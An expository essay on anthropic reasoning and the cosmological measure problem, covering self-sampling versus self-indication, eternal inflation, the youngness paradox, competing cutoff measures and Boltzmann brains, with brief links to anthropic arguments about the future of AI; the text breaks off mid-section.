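# What cosmology's measure problem implies for anthropic arguments about the future of AI

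## Observers as evidence, and why infinite universes make counting ambiguous

An anthropic argument is an inference about the world from one's existence as a particular kind of observer at a particular place and time. Cosmologists use such arguments to test theories of universes far larger than anyone can survey. Philosophers and people who think about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence have used the same reasoning to estimate how long humanity will last and whether we live inside a computer simulation. All of these arguments depend on counting observers. This is easy in a small world, but in an infinite one the answer depends on the method of counting, and cosmologists have found that one natural method gives absurd results.

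### Evidence about oneself

*Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius, 2016) illustrates the basic step, an ordinary inference, with an example. Suppose you and 20 friends have booked every room in a 21-room hotel. You remember from the brochure that either 20 of the rooms are red or only one is, and you think the two are about equally likely. Everyone picks a room at random, and yours turns out to be red. The chance of that was 20/21 if 20 rooms are red and 1/21 if only one is. Your red room therefore favours the first possibility by 20 to 1, and you should now be about 95% confident that 20 rooms are red.

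The inference works only because the evidence is about you. "Someone is in a red room" was bound to be true in either hotel, so learning it would teach you nothing, but "I am in a red room" could have been false. Philosophers call claims like the second self-locating, because they place the speaker somewhere in the world as well as describing it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) that cosmology can't do without evidence of this sort. If the universe is big enough and random enough, every possible human observation happens somewhere, if only in a brain formed by a chance fluctuation. Suppose that in one theory of such a universe, the radiation left over from the big bang is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the value astronomers measure, and in another it is 3.1 degrees. Under both theories, someone somewhere is practically certain to get a reading of 2.7, so "someone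 measured 2.7" can't favour either. By the same reasoning, no telescope could ever tell us anything about a universe of this size. Astronomers plainly do learn things from telescopes, so the reasoning must be wrong somewhere. Bostrom instead uses the self-locating evidence "we measured 2.7", and sets its probability under each theory equal to the fraction of observers who would get that reading if the theory were true.

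### Two rules and a coin toss

That repair requires specifying who is counted. An observer is roughly a being with a mind that could wonder about its own position in the world. Nobody has defined the category precisely, and Dorr and Arntzenius doubt that anyone can. The reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw. There are then two competing rules.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. The rule only specifies what probabilities to use and doesn't require an actual random process. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, remarks that there is no need for a "time-traveling stork" that might have dropped you anywhere in history.

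The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. People usually add it to SSA as a correction made before considering any other evidence.

Bostrom's incubator thought experiment, from the same paper, separates the two. A machine in an otherwise empty world of 100 numbered cells creates one person in cell 1, then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people, one in each remaining cell, and if it lands tails, the machine stops. Everyone knows the set-up, but nobody can see their cell's number from inside. You wake in a cell. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads, and how confident should you be after you step outside and find that yours is cell 1?

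Under SSA, you start with a probability of 1/2 for heads, because the coin is fair. You had a 1 in 100 chance of being the person in cell 1 if the coin fell heads, and were certain to be that person if it fell tails. When you see that you are in cell 1, Bayes' theorem gives heads a probability of (1/2 × 1/100) ÷ (1/2 × 1/100 + 1/2 × 1), which is 1/101, so you should now be about 99% sure that the coin fell tails.

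Under SIA, your existence favours heads by 100 to 1 because heads would create 100 times as many people, so your credence in heads starts at 100/101. Finding yourself in cell 1 then favours tails by 100 to 1. The two factors cancel, and your credence in heads ends at 1/2.

| Rule | Credence in heads, cell unknown | Credence in heads, on finding cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 100/101 | 1/2 |

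Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. In Bostrom's example for SSA, Adam and Eve know that they will have billions of descendants if Eve conceives. Under SSA, being one of the first two people out of billions is very unlikely, so Eve should put her chance of pregnancy at less than one in a billion, whatever she knows about human reproduction.

SIA faces an objection known as the "presumptuous philosopher", which is quoted in a set of online notes, *anthropic reasoning intro notes on bostrom*. Physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between a universe with a trillion trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since the larger universe is already about a trillion times more likely. Dorr and Arntzenius similarly object that anyone who favours hypotheses with more observers in this way should already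 be confident that, if the universe is finite, intelligent life evolves easily, although nobody yet has the evidence to settle that. They reject SIA, and so does Bostrom. SIA still has support largely because it cancels the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place among all humans that humanity's future will be short. Bostrom, in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, calls this possibly the strongest argument in SIA's favour.

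### Who counts, and in what units

Even after choosing between SSA and SIA, you still have to choose a reference class. In a smaller version of the incubator experiment from the same chapter, a man with a black beard always appears in Room 1, and something else appears in Room 2 only if the coin lands heads. You find that you are the man in Room 1. If the something else is a rock, your credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because you could not have been the rock. If it is a man with a white beard, SSA lowers your credence to 1/3. Your credence therefore depends on whether your reference class includes the occupant of Room 2, even though you already know you are not that occupant.

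Bostrom's list of borderline cases of observers includes chimpanzees, people who cannot follow anthropic reasoning, superintelligent computers and "posthumans". Whether these count as observers matters only when the hypotheses being compared differ in how many observers there are, as they do in any argument about how large the future will be.

Another open question is whether to count whole lives or observer-moments, which are short stretches of a single observer's experience. Suppose one person spends two hours in Room 1 and another spends one hour in Room 2, both in the dark and with no memory of how long they have been there. Each should assign a probability of 1/2 to being in Room 1 if we count people, but 2/3 if we count observer-moments, as Bostrom does in *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the book. He adds that a mind running on a faster computer would plausibly have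 more observer-moments per second, so the choice of unit could matter a great deal for digital minds.

Bostrom also uses observer-moments to avoid SSA's odd result for the coin. He proposes that a person who has just learned which room they are in may restrict the reference class to moments with that same knowledge. In the 100-cell case, every moment in the restricted class is in cell 1 whichever way the coin fell, so learning the cell number favours neither heads nor tails. The credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2 without SIA, whereas the wider reference class gave 1/101.

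### How inflation makes endless universes

The worlds considered so far have been finite. Taken to its limit, SIA would make us certain that the real world is infinite, since an infinite population outweighs any finite one. But physics gives us reasons, independent of SIA, to take infinite worlds seriously.

Inflation is a burst of exponential expansion in the very early universe. In his 2006 talk *Eternal inflation and its implications*, the cosmologist Alan Guth explains how it accounts for the universe's great size, uniformity and geometrical flatness. In the picture that is easiest to follow, the expansion comes from a "false vacuum", a high-energy state of space whose gravity pushes things apart. This state is unstable, and where it decays, inflation stops and the energy turns into hot matter. Later inhabitants of that region will think of this as their big bang.

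The false vacuum decays like a radioactive substance, with some fraction decaying in each interval and some always remaining. But it also expands as it decays, and Guth notes that in any successful model it expands much faster than it decays. The amount of false vacuum therefore keeps growing, and once inflation starts, it always continues somewhere. Physicists call this eternal inflation.

Guth illustrates it with a one-dimensional strip of false vacuum. At each step the strip triples in length, and a third of it decays into what Guth calls a pocket universe, a region where inflation has ended and stars, planets and observers can form. After one step there is one pocket universe and two stretches of false vacuum, each as long as the original strip. Each stretch then triples and loses a third in the same way, which adds two more universes and leaves four stretches. The next step adds four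 universes and leaves eight stretches, and the process never ends.

The same calculation applies to real space, though it has three dimensions and the decay is random. In the time it takes distances to grow by a factor of e (about 2.718), volumes grow by e³, or about 20. Inflation is eternal if more than about a twentieth of the false vacuum survives each such interval. *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (2026) gives the exact condition for eternal inflation when the false vacuum decays by forming bubbles, Γ < 9H⁴/4π, where Γ is the rate at which bubbles form per unit of volume and time and H is the rate of expansion. Another family of models has no false vacuum, and the field that drives inflation rolls steadily downhill. Guth finds the same threshold in these models, where inflation is eternal if quantum fluctuations carry the field back uphill in more than one region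 in 20.

Guth thought in 2006 that inflation was almost always eternal, but this is not settled. The physicist Oliver Janssen stresses in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) that the pocket universes are a hypothesis without experimental confirmation. Some string theorists suspect that a consistent theory of gravity forbids eternal inflation. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025), a survey of such conjectures, reports that one of them would rule it out, but cautions that this could be a "lamppost effect", a product of where theorists are able to look. *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* concludes that the classical form of a related conjecture still allows a false vacuum to inflate forever. The universe could also be infinite without eternal inflation. As Bostrom points out, standard big bang cosmology allows space to be infinite, with infinitely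 many planets.

### Infinity divided by infinity

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the probability of an observation is the fraction of observers who make it. An eternally inflating universe contains infinitely many observers of every possible kind, so that fraction is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

Guth uses the whole numbers to show that a fraction of an infinite collection can depend on the order in which you count. Most people would say that half of the whole numbers are odd. If you list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the fraction of odd numbers among the first N does approach 1/2 as N grows. But if you list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every whole number still appears exactly once and the fraction approaches 2/3.

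A measure is a rule that assigns relative weights to events or observers, which settles such questions where simple counting gives infinity divided by infinity. In Dorr and Arntzenius's formal version, it gives each property a weight between 0 and 1. A property that everything has gets 1, and if two properties exclude each other, the weight of having one or the other is the sum of their weights. The weight of a property then serves as the probability that you have it. Most measures in cosmology use a cutoff, which means that one counts the events inside a boundary in spacetime and then moves the boundary outward to infinity. Stopping the list of numbers after the first N is a simple example of a cutoff.

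Dorr and Arntzenius see nothing wrong with preferring a simple ordering, like the first list, to a contrived one, like the second, and they think this preference gives a good answer in many infinite worlds. But some worlds have more than one simple ordering. In one of their examples, houses line an endless road with a wall across it. The houses are 100 metres apart to the west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. If you count the houses within a given distance of the wall and let that distance grow, the probability that you live in the west comes out as 100/101. If you count outward by adding the same number of houses on each side, it comes out as 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius suggest averaging the two, with more weight on the simpler rule.

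Counting is also ambiguous in eternal inflation, and relativity makes the problem worse. Guth explains that the pocket universes have no single order of formation in which to count them. Each pocket fills the whole region that a signal from its birth could ever reach, so no signal can pass from the birth of one pocket to the birth of another. Relativity then allows observers to disagree about which birth came first without either being mistaken. A physicist can still choose a way of slicing spacetime into successive moments and count up to a late one, but different slicings give different fractions. The most obvious slicing leads to the youngness paradox, in which almost all observers live in the youngest universes that can contain them.

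*Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) acknowledges that a physicist may deny that we should think of ourselves as random observers weighted by volume. But the paper notes that rejecting volume weighting also means losing a standard explanation of why inflation began at all, which is that inflating regions, however rare at first, soon take up nearly all the volume. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that nothing in the structure of the physical world fixes self-locating probabilities, and that any principle added to supply them is a bare postulate. The paper extends this doubt from quantum mechanics to the cosmological multiverse, anthropic arguments and the simulation hypothesis.

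Whether or not that pessimism is right, anyone who draws a number from an anthropic argument has used a counting rule, which consists of a reference class, a unit of counting and, for infinite worlds, a measure. Several arguments about the future of AI depend on such rules. The doomsday argument uses a count of all the humans who will ever live. Arguments from our early place in history or in cosmic time compare us with the biological or digital minds that might come later. Simulation arguments compare the number of simulated people with the number of unsimulated ones.

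## How the youngness paradox arises

The youngness paradox comes from one of the simplest ways of counting events in an eternally inflating universe, the proper-time cutoff. Proper time is the time measured by a freely moving clock. Physicists imagine filling a patch of inflating space with such clocks, all set to zero, and letting them drift as space expands. They count every observation that happens before the local clock reads some time t, then let t grow without limit. This gives definite answers, which Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007) point out in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* do not depend on initial conditions, but the answers are absurd.

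### Why newborn universes dominate the count

In *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* (2000), Guth derives the paradox from two facts about the false vacuum. Its volume grows by a factor of e about every 10⁻³⁷ seconds, and pocket universes form in it at a steady rate per unit of volume, so the number forming at any moment grows just as fast. In one second, both grow by a factor of e^(10³⁷), a number with about 4 × 10³⁶ digits.

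Of the pocket universes that exist at a late cutoff time, about 63% formed in the last 10⁻³⁷ seconds, and more than 99.99% formed in the last 10⁻³⁶ seconds. The fraction that are more than a second old is about exp(−10³⁷). Choosing a later cutoff doesn't make older universes more common, because even more new ones will have formed by then.

A universe that is 10⁻³⁶ seconds old contains no ordinary observers, but exponential growth produces the same proportions at every age. Suppose observers can't exist until a universe is ten billion years old. Among universes at least that old, only a fraction exp(−10³⁷) are more than a second older than ten billion years. So nearly all observers live almost as early as observers can exist.

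Older universes are larger and might contain more observers, but this makes almost no difference. Over the past billion years, a typical large region of our universe has grown in volume by about a quarter, whereas the number of pocket universes grows by a factor of roughly exp(3 × 10⁵³) in the same time.

### One set of facts, two counts

Guth also uses a toy model, which leaves out nearly all of the physics, to ask how old a typical observer's universe is. A single time applies everywhere. One pocket universe forms at step 0, two form at step 1, and in general 2ⁿ form at step n. Every universe lasts for the same long time and then disappears, with observers spread evenly through its life.

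Guth requires only that each universe last for many steps, so suppose each lasts 100. One way to count universes is to include every one formed up to a fixed time. By step 10, 2,047 universes have formed. Of these, 1,024 formed at that step, 512 one step earlier, and 256 one step before that. Only 255, about an eighth, are three or more steps old.

In general, if the cutoff is at step n, universes at least k steps old formed at step n − k or earlier. There are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 of these, out of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 in total, so their share approaches 2⁻ᵏ as n grows. (Universes that have already disappeared have a negligible effect on this.) The share of observers at age k or more is also about 2⁻ᵏ, whether you count only those alive at the cutoff or everyone who has lived up to then. Guth gives the average age as one step, which is right for the universes that exist at the cutoff. The average over everyone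 who has lived so far is one and a half steps.

The other way is to count every universe that formed by step n and follow each one to the end of its life, even past step n. Observers are then spread evenly over ages from 0 to 100 steps, so their average age is 50 steps wherever you put the cutoff.

| Age of the observer's universe | Share of observers, cutoff at a fixed time | Share of observers, every universe followed to its end |
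|---|---|---|
| At least 1 step | 1/2 | 99% |
| At least 10 steps | 1/1,024 | 90% |
| At least 50 steps | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 50% |

Both columns describe the same universes and the same observers. Take a universe that forms at step 5 and lasts until step 105. A fixed-time cutoff at step 10 includes only the first five steps of its life. If you move the cutoff to step 105, you count its whole life, so you don't leave anyone out forever. But by then another 2¹⁰⁵ universes have just formed, and you haven't yet counted their later observers. However far you move the cutoff, the newest universes make up about half of the total. If universes ever stopped forming, both methods would eventually count every life in full and give the same answer. If universes keep forming forever, the methods never agree, because the answer depends on the order in which you count, just as the share of odd numbers depends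 on the order in which you list the whole numbers.

Guth admitted he did not know how to resolve this. Perhaps no meaningful probability exists for the age at which a typical observer lives. Perhaps one or both of the cutoffs are mistaken, and a correct analysis would give a unique answer. Or perhaps the cutoff is part of the physical theory, in which case the two columns belong to two different, self-consistent theories.

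### What the cutoff implies about other civilizations

To show how strange the fixed-time rule is, Guth uses it to ask whether the visible universe contains a civilization more advanced than ours, a question that should have nothing to do with inflation.

Suppose a civilization needs some minimum time after its big bang to become as advanced as we are. Since we exist, our universe is at least that old. If another civilization in it is one second ahead of us, our universe must be at least one second older than the minimum. But under the proper-time cutoff, universes less than a second past the minimum outnumber older ones by about exp(10³⁷) to 1. If all we know is that our universe is old enough for us, we should be practically certain that no other civilization in it is even a second ahead.

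The argument works for any definition of "advanced", and it doesn't require a sharp minimum time for reaching our level. Guth thinks that if the probability of reaching our level rose gradually with time, the calculation would be more complicated but the result would be the same.

The youngness argument would explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing, but Guth finds it more plausible that the result is "merely a symptom" of using the wrong probability distribution. The argument uses no information about biology or how civilizations develop, so its conclusion comes almost entirely from the counting rule. The same worry applies to inferring that digital minds will be rare from the fact that we are not digital minds.

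### What the cutoff implies about the sky

The lack of alien signals is consistent with the proper-time cutoff, so the civilizations argument can't refute it, but the temperature of the cosmic microwave background can. This radiation, left over from the big bang, cools as the universe expands, so its temperature gives observers a rough measure of their universe's age. Astronomers measure 2.73 K (degrees above absolute zero). According to Tegmark, in *What does inflation really predict?*, the probability of seeing a temperature below 3 K under the proper-time cutoff would be about 10^(−10⁵⁶), a decimal with about 10⁵⁶ zeros after the point. Tegmark calls this the coolness problem.

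Bousso and colleagues give a general formula for the age at which observers live. By time t, the number of pocket universes like ours that have formed is proportional to exp(3Ht). Here H is the expansion rate of the fastest-inflating space, and the 3 comes from the three dimensions of space. An observation made when a universe has age a falls before the cutoff only if that universe formed before time t − a. The number of universes that did so is proportional to exp(3H(t − a)). The part that depends on t is the same for every age, so it cancels when we compare ages. This leaves

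probability of living at age a ∝ f(a) × exp(−3Ha),

where f(a) is the rate at which observations happen in a single universe of age a, within a region that expands along with it.

We can reasonably expect f to have a broad peak at around ten billion years, because there were no stars or galaxies early on and there will be no usable energy in the far future. But f changes over billions of years, whereas the exponential changes over a tiny fraction of a second. Bousso and colleagues take H to be close to the Planck scale, where physicists expect ordinary ideas of space and time to break down. On that assumption, for every observer who lives 13.7 billion years after the big bang, as we do, there are about exp(10⁶⁰) who live at 13 billion years. The exponent is larger than Guth's numbers would give because Bousso and colleagues assume faster inflation, but either figure leads to the same conclusion.

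This derivation treats each pocket universe as a box that doesn't expand into its surroundings, but the walls of real pocket universes move outward at close to the speed of light. Bousso and colleagues repeat the calculation with the exact geometry and find the same dependence on age, so the moving walls don't give older pocket universes an advantage.

They also address the objection that nobody observes the age of the universe directly. At any given age, the background temperature varies from place to place by about one part in 100,000, so a reading of 2.7 K could come from an unusually cold patch of a younger universe. If we ignore all observers who live before the universe is ten billion years old, the formula predicts a temperature of about 3.3 K, with a very small spread. A reading of 2.7 K is less likely than one of 3.3 K by a factor of about exp(3 × 10⁸). This factor is far smaller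 than the others, because cold patches are much more common than old universes under this rule, but it is still large enough to exclude the rule.

The calculation started at ten billion years. Nothing in the formula justifies that starting point, and an earlier one makes the conflict worse. Evolution takes billions of years, but a random quantum fluctuation could in principle assemble an observer in the hot early universe. Such an event is extremely improbable, yet the exponential weighting toward early times is so strong that these observers would outnumber all the others. Bousso and colleagues call them "Boltzmann babies", after Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by random fluctuation, with false memories, rather than by evolution. Under the proper-time cutoff, a typical observer is a Boltzmann baby and sees a hot, dense universe.

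### Why cosmologists rejected the measure

The paradox grew out of a result that its discoverers took more seriously than the paradox itself. In *Do We Live in the Center of the World?* (1994), Linde, Linde and Mezhlumian considered a universe that starts as a single inflating region, and asked what a typical region with today's density would look like after 15 billion years. They found that most of the volume at that density lies near the centre of a huge, spherical region of lower density, so a typical observer would seem to live at the centre of the world.

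The reason is again that inflating longer produces more volume. Regions expand fastest when the field that drives inflation has its highest possible energy. Those that stay at that energy longest grow the most but have less time left to reach today's density. Most of the final volume therefore comes from regions that stayed as long as they could and then lost energy unusually fast, through a series of large quantum jumps in the same direction. Such jumps are rare, but the extra volume outweighs their rarity. They also leave the energy lower at the centre of the region than around it, which produces the low-density hole.

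Linde and colleagues were confident in this result about where the volume is, which they had checked by four methods, including computer simulations. But they said that whether we should expect to find ourselves there depends on the choice of measure. Their longer follow-up paper, *Nonperturbative Amplifications of Inhomogeneities in a Self-Reproducing Universe*, still left open whether they had found a mathematical curiosity or a real prediction.

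Later authors were less willing to leave the question open. In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, Guth and Vanchurin (2011) conclude from the strength of the bias that the proper-time cutoff "can be ruled out on this basis". Bousso and colleagues treat a measure as part of a cosmological theory, to be tested like any other part. A measure should be simple, general, well defined and consistent with what we see. If a theory implies that our observations had a probability of exp(−10⁶⁰), we should reject it.

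Guth argues that probabilities can be meaningful even though we have only one universe to observe, as long as a theory makes a strong enough prediction. Twenty heads in a row from a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, as does a ball landing in one particular slot of a roulette wheel with a million slots. If a theory had said in advance that either outcome was this unlikely, seeing it should surprise us equally in both cases, even though the wheel was spun only once.

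The measured temperature is evidence that at least one of three assumptions is false: that inflation is eternal, that we are typical observers, or that the proper-time cutoff is the right way to count. The cutoff is the easiest to give up, because Guth describes it as the most naive choice and nothing in the physics of inflation requires it. Other cutoffs applied to the same universe avoid the conflict. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) reports that the bias towards youth becomes "very mild" if one measures time by how much space has expanded.

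It would also be a mistake to accept the conclusion about civilizations just because it fits the silence we observe. The same rule, with the same exponential factor, implies that we shouldn't see the background temperature of 2.73 K that we do see. Since the rule fails so badly where we can test it, it gives us no reason to believe what it implies about aliens.

Andrei Linde suggested repairing the proper-time cutoff by giving extra weight to observations that take longer to arise, by a factor of exp(3HΔt), where Δt is the time they take. Bousso and colleagues tried several definitions of Δt and found none that worked. In one attempt, they set Δt to the time a universe takes, on average, to cool to the observed temperature. This overcorrects, because an observation made in an abnormally cold patch of a young universe gets the full extra weight for a long cooling time that never happened.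 The lowest possible temperature then becomes overwhelmingly likely. *Stationary Measure in the Multiverse* (2008) responds that the paradox disappears if one corrects each possible history separately before averaging.

### Whether the paradox is an artefact of the time coordinate

Another response is that the paradox isn't about anything real. Observers can disagree about which of two pocket universes formed first, so calling one of them young may only reflect a choice of coordinates. *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Easther and Lim, 2007) works out this idea in detail.

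Easther and Lim begin with de Sitter space, which is empty space that expands exponentially, as the false vacuum does. Suppose that one pocket universe forms at position x₁ and time t₁, and another forms at position x₂ and a later time t₂. We can define a new time coordinate t′ = t + bx, where b is a constant, which tilts the slices of spacetime that count as single moments. If b = (t₁ − t₂)/(x₂ − x₁), the two universes form at the same moment, and if b is somewhat further from zero, the second one forms first. De Sitter space has the same geometry in either description, so neither time coordinate is more correct than the other. Observers in the false vacuum can't determine the order either, because the wall of a new pocket universe expands at the speed of light and no signal from it can reach them before the wall does. Easther and Lim conclude that in an unbroken de Sitter space, the paradox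 is a curiosity with no predictive power.

The argument no longer works if the false vacuum contains a physical clock that every observer can read. Easther and Lim consider several candidates for such a clock. Ordinary matter fails because expansion thins it out until there is less than one particle in the region an observer can see. A slowly changing field fails because random quantum fluctuations eventually swamp its motion. But a field that points in a fixed direction in time and never fades would work. Pocket universes would then have objective formation dates, and the paradox would be a real problem. The same would be true if the walls moved more slowly than light, because observers could then send each other signals and agree on who met a wall first.

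Easther and Lim admit that their clock field is contrived, but they also find a clock in a more familiar model, in which Garriga, Guth and Vilenkin assume an initial time with no pocket universes. The volume of spacetime in an observer's past, calculated back to that time, then measures how much time has passed. Since our universe is old, Easther and Lim tentatively infer that the false vacuum it came from had no such clock.

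Easther and Lim are right that without a clock, no pocket universe is young or old relative to the others in any absolute sense. But this doesn't solve the proper-time cutoff's problem, because, as they show, the paradox appears in any slicing one chooses. If you tilt the starting patch and run the clocks again, you will count different universes, but most of them will still be newborn. The conflict with astronomy also remains, because it depends on the temperature that observers measure inside their own universe, which is the same in all coordinates, and not on which universe formed first. The freedom to choose coordinates is therefore another reason to distrust the proper-time cutoff.

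It is hard to construct a measure that avoids such choices. Salem (2011), in *Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse*, notes that both common approaches pick out a preferred frame of reference. One does so through the surface on which the counting starts, and the other through the initial conditions around a single observer's path. That frame is part of the counting rule, though, and observers could not detect it in their surroundings as they could a physical clock.

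Even a physical clock would not determine how to count observers. Guth's toy model already has a time that applies everywhere and a definite order in which universes form, yet the average observer lives about one step into a universe's life under one cutoff and 50 steps in under the other. The results differ because only one method counts the part of each universe's life that lies beyond the cutoff, and knowing when each universe formed does not show which method is right.

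## How cosmologists choose between measures

Cosmologists rejected the proper-time cutoff by working out what a typical observer would see under it, and they compare the other measures the same way. The choice matters a lot because, as Bousso and colleagues point out, two measures often give exponentially different odds for the same pair of observations.

### The main candidates

Salem describes two common kinds of measure, global and local. A global measure applies a cutoff to everything that happens in the future of a starting patch of inflating space. A local measure counts only what happens near a single path through spacetime, such as the path of one drifting particle.

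The proper-time cutoff is a global measure that sets its boundary at a fixed time on local clocks, and the youngness paradox rules it out. The scale-factor cutoff is also global, but it measures time by expansion. Its time t obeys dt = H dτ, where τ is proper time and H is the local rate of expansion, so t increases by one whenever distances grow by a factor of e, however long that takes. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) describes this cutoff using an imagined dust of test particles spread evenly through the starting patch. Expansion thins the dust, and counting stops wherever its density falls below a set level.

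Measuring time by expansion removes almost all the bias towards young universes, because all inflating space then grows at the same rate, about 20-fold in volume per unit of t. A universe therefore loses weight with age only in proportion to its expansion.

Salem compares regions where the cosmic background radiation is at 2.75 K with regions where it has cooled to 2.73 K. Under the proper-time cutoff, the warmer regions take up about exp(10⁴⁸) times as much volume. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the two take up about the same volume. A universe grows by about 2% in volume as it cools by this amount, so about 2% fewer universes have reached the lower temperature, but each of those is 2% larger. De Simone and colleagues find that objects at a given density have the same weight whether they form early or late.

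The definition is less clear where matter has collapsed into galaxies, because the dust there stops thinning and scale-factor time almost stops too. De Simone and colleagues consider several ways to smooth this out and find none more plausible than the others, though all give essentially the same answer about Boltzmann brains.

Linde's stationary measure uses proper time but starts the clock separately for each kind of event. In eternal inflation, the number of events of every kind eventually grows at the same exponential rate, but some kinds take longer than others to reach that rate. The stationary measure compares them at equal times after each has reached it, so observers don't get less weight for taking billions of years to evolve.

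Pocket-based counting doesn't use a global time. You estimate how common each kind of pocket universe is, then count the observers in an equal sample of each kind. The sample is a comoving volume, a region that expands with the matter in it, and you follow it through its whole future. This method has no bias towards youth. It resembles the second method in Guth's toy model, which follows every universe to the end of its life.

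The causal patch measure is local. You follow one path until it ends, usually in a region where space collapses, and count only the events that could send a signal to the path before then. This excludes the growing volume elsewhere that causes the youngness paradox. You repeat the count for every possible history of the path and weight each history by its quantum probability. A close variant, the causal diamond, also requires that a signal from the start of the path could have reached the event.

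| Measure | What you count | What you leave out | Bias towards young universes | Boltzmann brains | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper-time cutoff | Events before local clocks reach a set time | Later events, including most of the lives of the newest universes | Overwhelming | Brains that form in the hot early universe dominate | Background temperature far too high |
| Scale-factor cutoff | Events before space has expanded by a set factor | Events after that much expansion | Mild | In the minority if vacua decay fast enough | Unclear definition inside galaxies |
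| Stationary measure | Events up to a set time after each kind reaches steady growth | Events after that time | Removed | In the minority | Extreme values of some constants |
| Pocket-based counting | All events in an equal sample of each kind of pocket | The rest of each pocket | None | Dominate in the original version | Extreme values of some constants |
| Causal patch | Events that could send a signal to one path | Everything beyond that horizon | No serious bias | In the minority if vacua decay fast enough | Depends on initial conditions; favours negative vacuum energy |

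### Physical constants and initial conditions

A measure can also fail by predicting the wrong constants of nature. Inflation continued inside our pocket universe before hot matter filled it, and the longer this phase lasts, the larger a universe becomes. If a measure gives full weight to this extra volume, and the amount of inflation depends on some quantity that varies between pocket universes, then nearly all observers will live where that quantity's value produces a great deal of inflation. Salem calls this problem runaway inflation.

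The same quantity usually affects the density contrast, the size of the small early variations in density that grew into galaxies. The gain in volume would push the density contrast towards values at which observers are very rare, until their rarity cancelled the gain. But the measured density contrast is well inside the range that allows observers, and so is the strength of gravity. De Simone and colleagues report that both the stationary measure and pocket-based counting have this problem.

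The scale-factor cutoff avoids it by the same cancellation as before. A universe that inflates more has more room for observers, but it takes more scale-factor time to produce them, and correspondingly fewer universes have reached that time. Salem admits that the argument against the other measures isn't conclusive, because some unknown effect could hold the varying quantities in place. But it would have to hold all of them in place, which Salem thinks is very unlikely.

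Some cosmologists also want a measure whose predictions don't depend on how the multiverse began. The causal patch fails this test because what a single path runs into depends on where it started. De Simone and colleagues call this unattractive, because eternal inflation settles into the same late-time behaviour whatever its starting point. This objection is weaker than a conflict with astronomical observations, and a theory of how the universe began could supply the missing starting point.

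Nor does independence from initial conditions lead to a unique answer. Giudice, McCullough and You (2021), in *Self-Organised Localisation*, explain that any measure based on volume gives probabilities that don't depend on the starting point, but that these probabilities still depend on the choice of clock. They write down a continuous family of clocks,

dt_ξ/dt = (H/H₀)^(1−ξ),

where t is proper time, H₀ is a fixed reference rate and ξ is any number from 0 to 1. Setting ξ = 1 gives proper time, and ξ = 0 gives a clock that runs with expansion, as scale-factor time does. Each clock has its own steady state and its own probabilities.

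### The Boltzmann brain test

Astronomers observe that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the simplest explanation is vacuum energy, the energy of empty space. If this energy never changes, matter will thin out until the universe is almost entirely empty space at a temperature of about 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Random fluctuations occur even at this temperature, and given enough time, they will produce Boltzmann brains with false memories.

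Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates how many Boltzmann brains to expect. Fluctuations produce a brain of about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons at a rate of around exp(−10⁶⁶), which is so small that it makes no difference whether you measure it per second or per billion years. A universe the size of our observable one would almost certainly contain no such brains if it lasted only as long as ours has so far, but about exp(10¹²²) of them if it lasted exp(10¹²²) seconds. Carroll puts the number of ordinary observers between 10¹¹, roughly the number of people who have ever lived, and 10¹²⁴, depending partly on how one counts conscious observers in computer simulations. Even the higher figure is negligible next to exp(10¹²²).

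An eternally inflating multiverse contains infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, so comparing their numbers requires a measure. Pocket-based counting gives a bad result, because a fixed sample of a pocket universe contains a finite number of ordinary observers but produces Boltzmann brains forever. Bousso and colleagues note that a later refinement responds to this problem, but they consider the refinement ad hoc.

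Under the scale-factor cutoff, the ratio can be finite. De Simone and colleagues start with a model that has three kinds of vacuum. A high-energy false vacuum decays into a habitable vacuum, where both ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains can exist, and the habitable vacuum later decays into a final vacuum that never decays. If the habitable vacuum decays faster than the false vacuum, then

Boltzmann brains ÷ ordinary observers ≈ κ_BB ÷ κ_decay,

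where κ_BB is the rate at which the habitable vacuum produces brains and κ_decay is the rate at which it decays.

A small region of the habitable vacuum lasts for an average time proportional to 1/κ_decay. It produces Boltzmann brains at the rate κ_BB, so the expected number of brains before it decays is proportional to κ_BB/κ_decay. The region also grows enormously during this time, but the cutoff's mild bias towards youth cancels the growth.

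The formula leaves out the density of ordinary observers because the rates are so small, with estimates ranging from exp(−10¹²⁰) to exp(−10¹⁶). Even a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of life evolving in a region as large as our visible universe would make no practical difference to the ratio.

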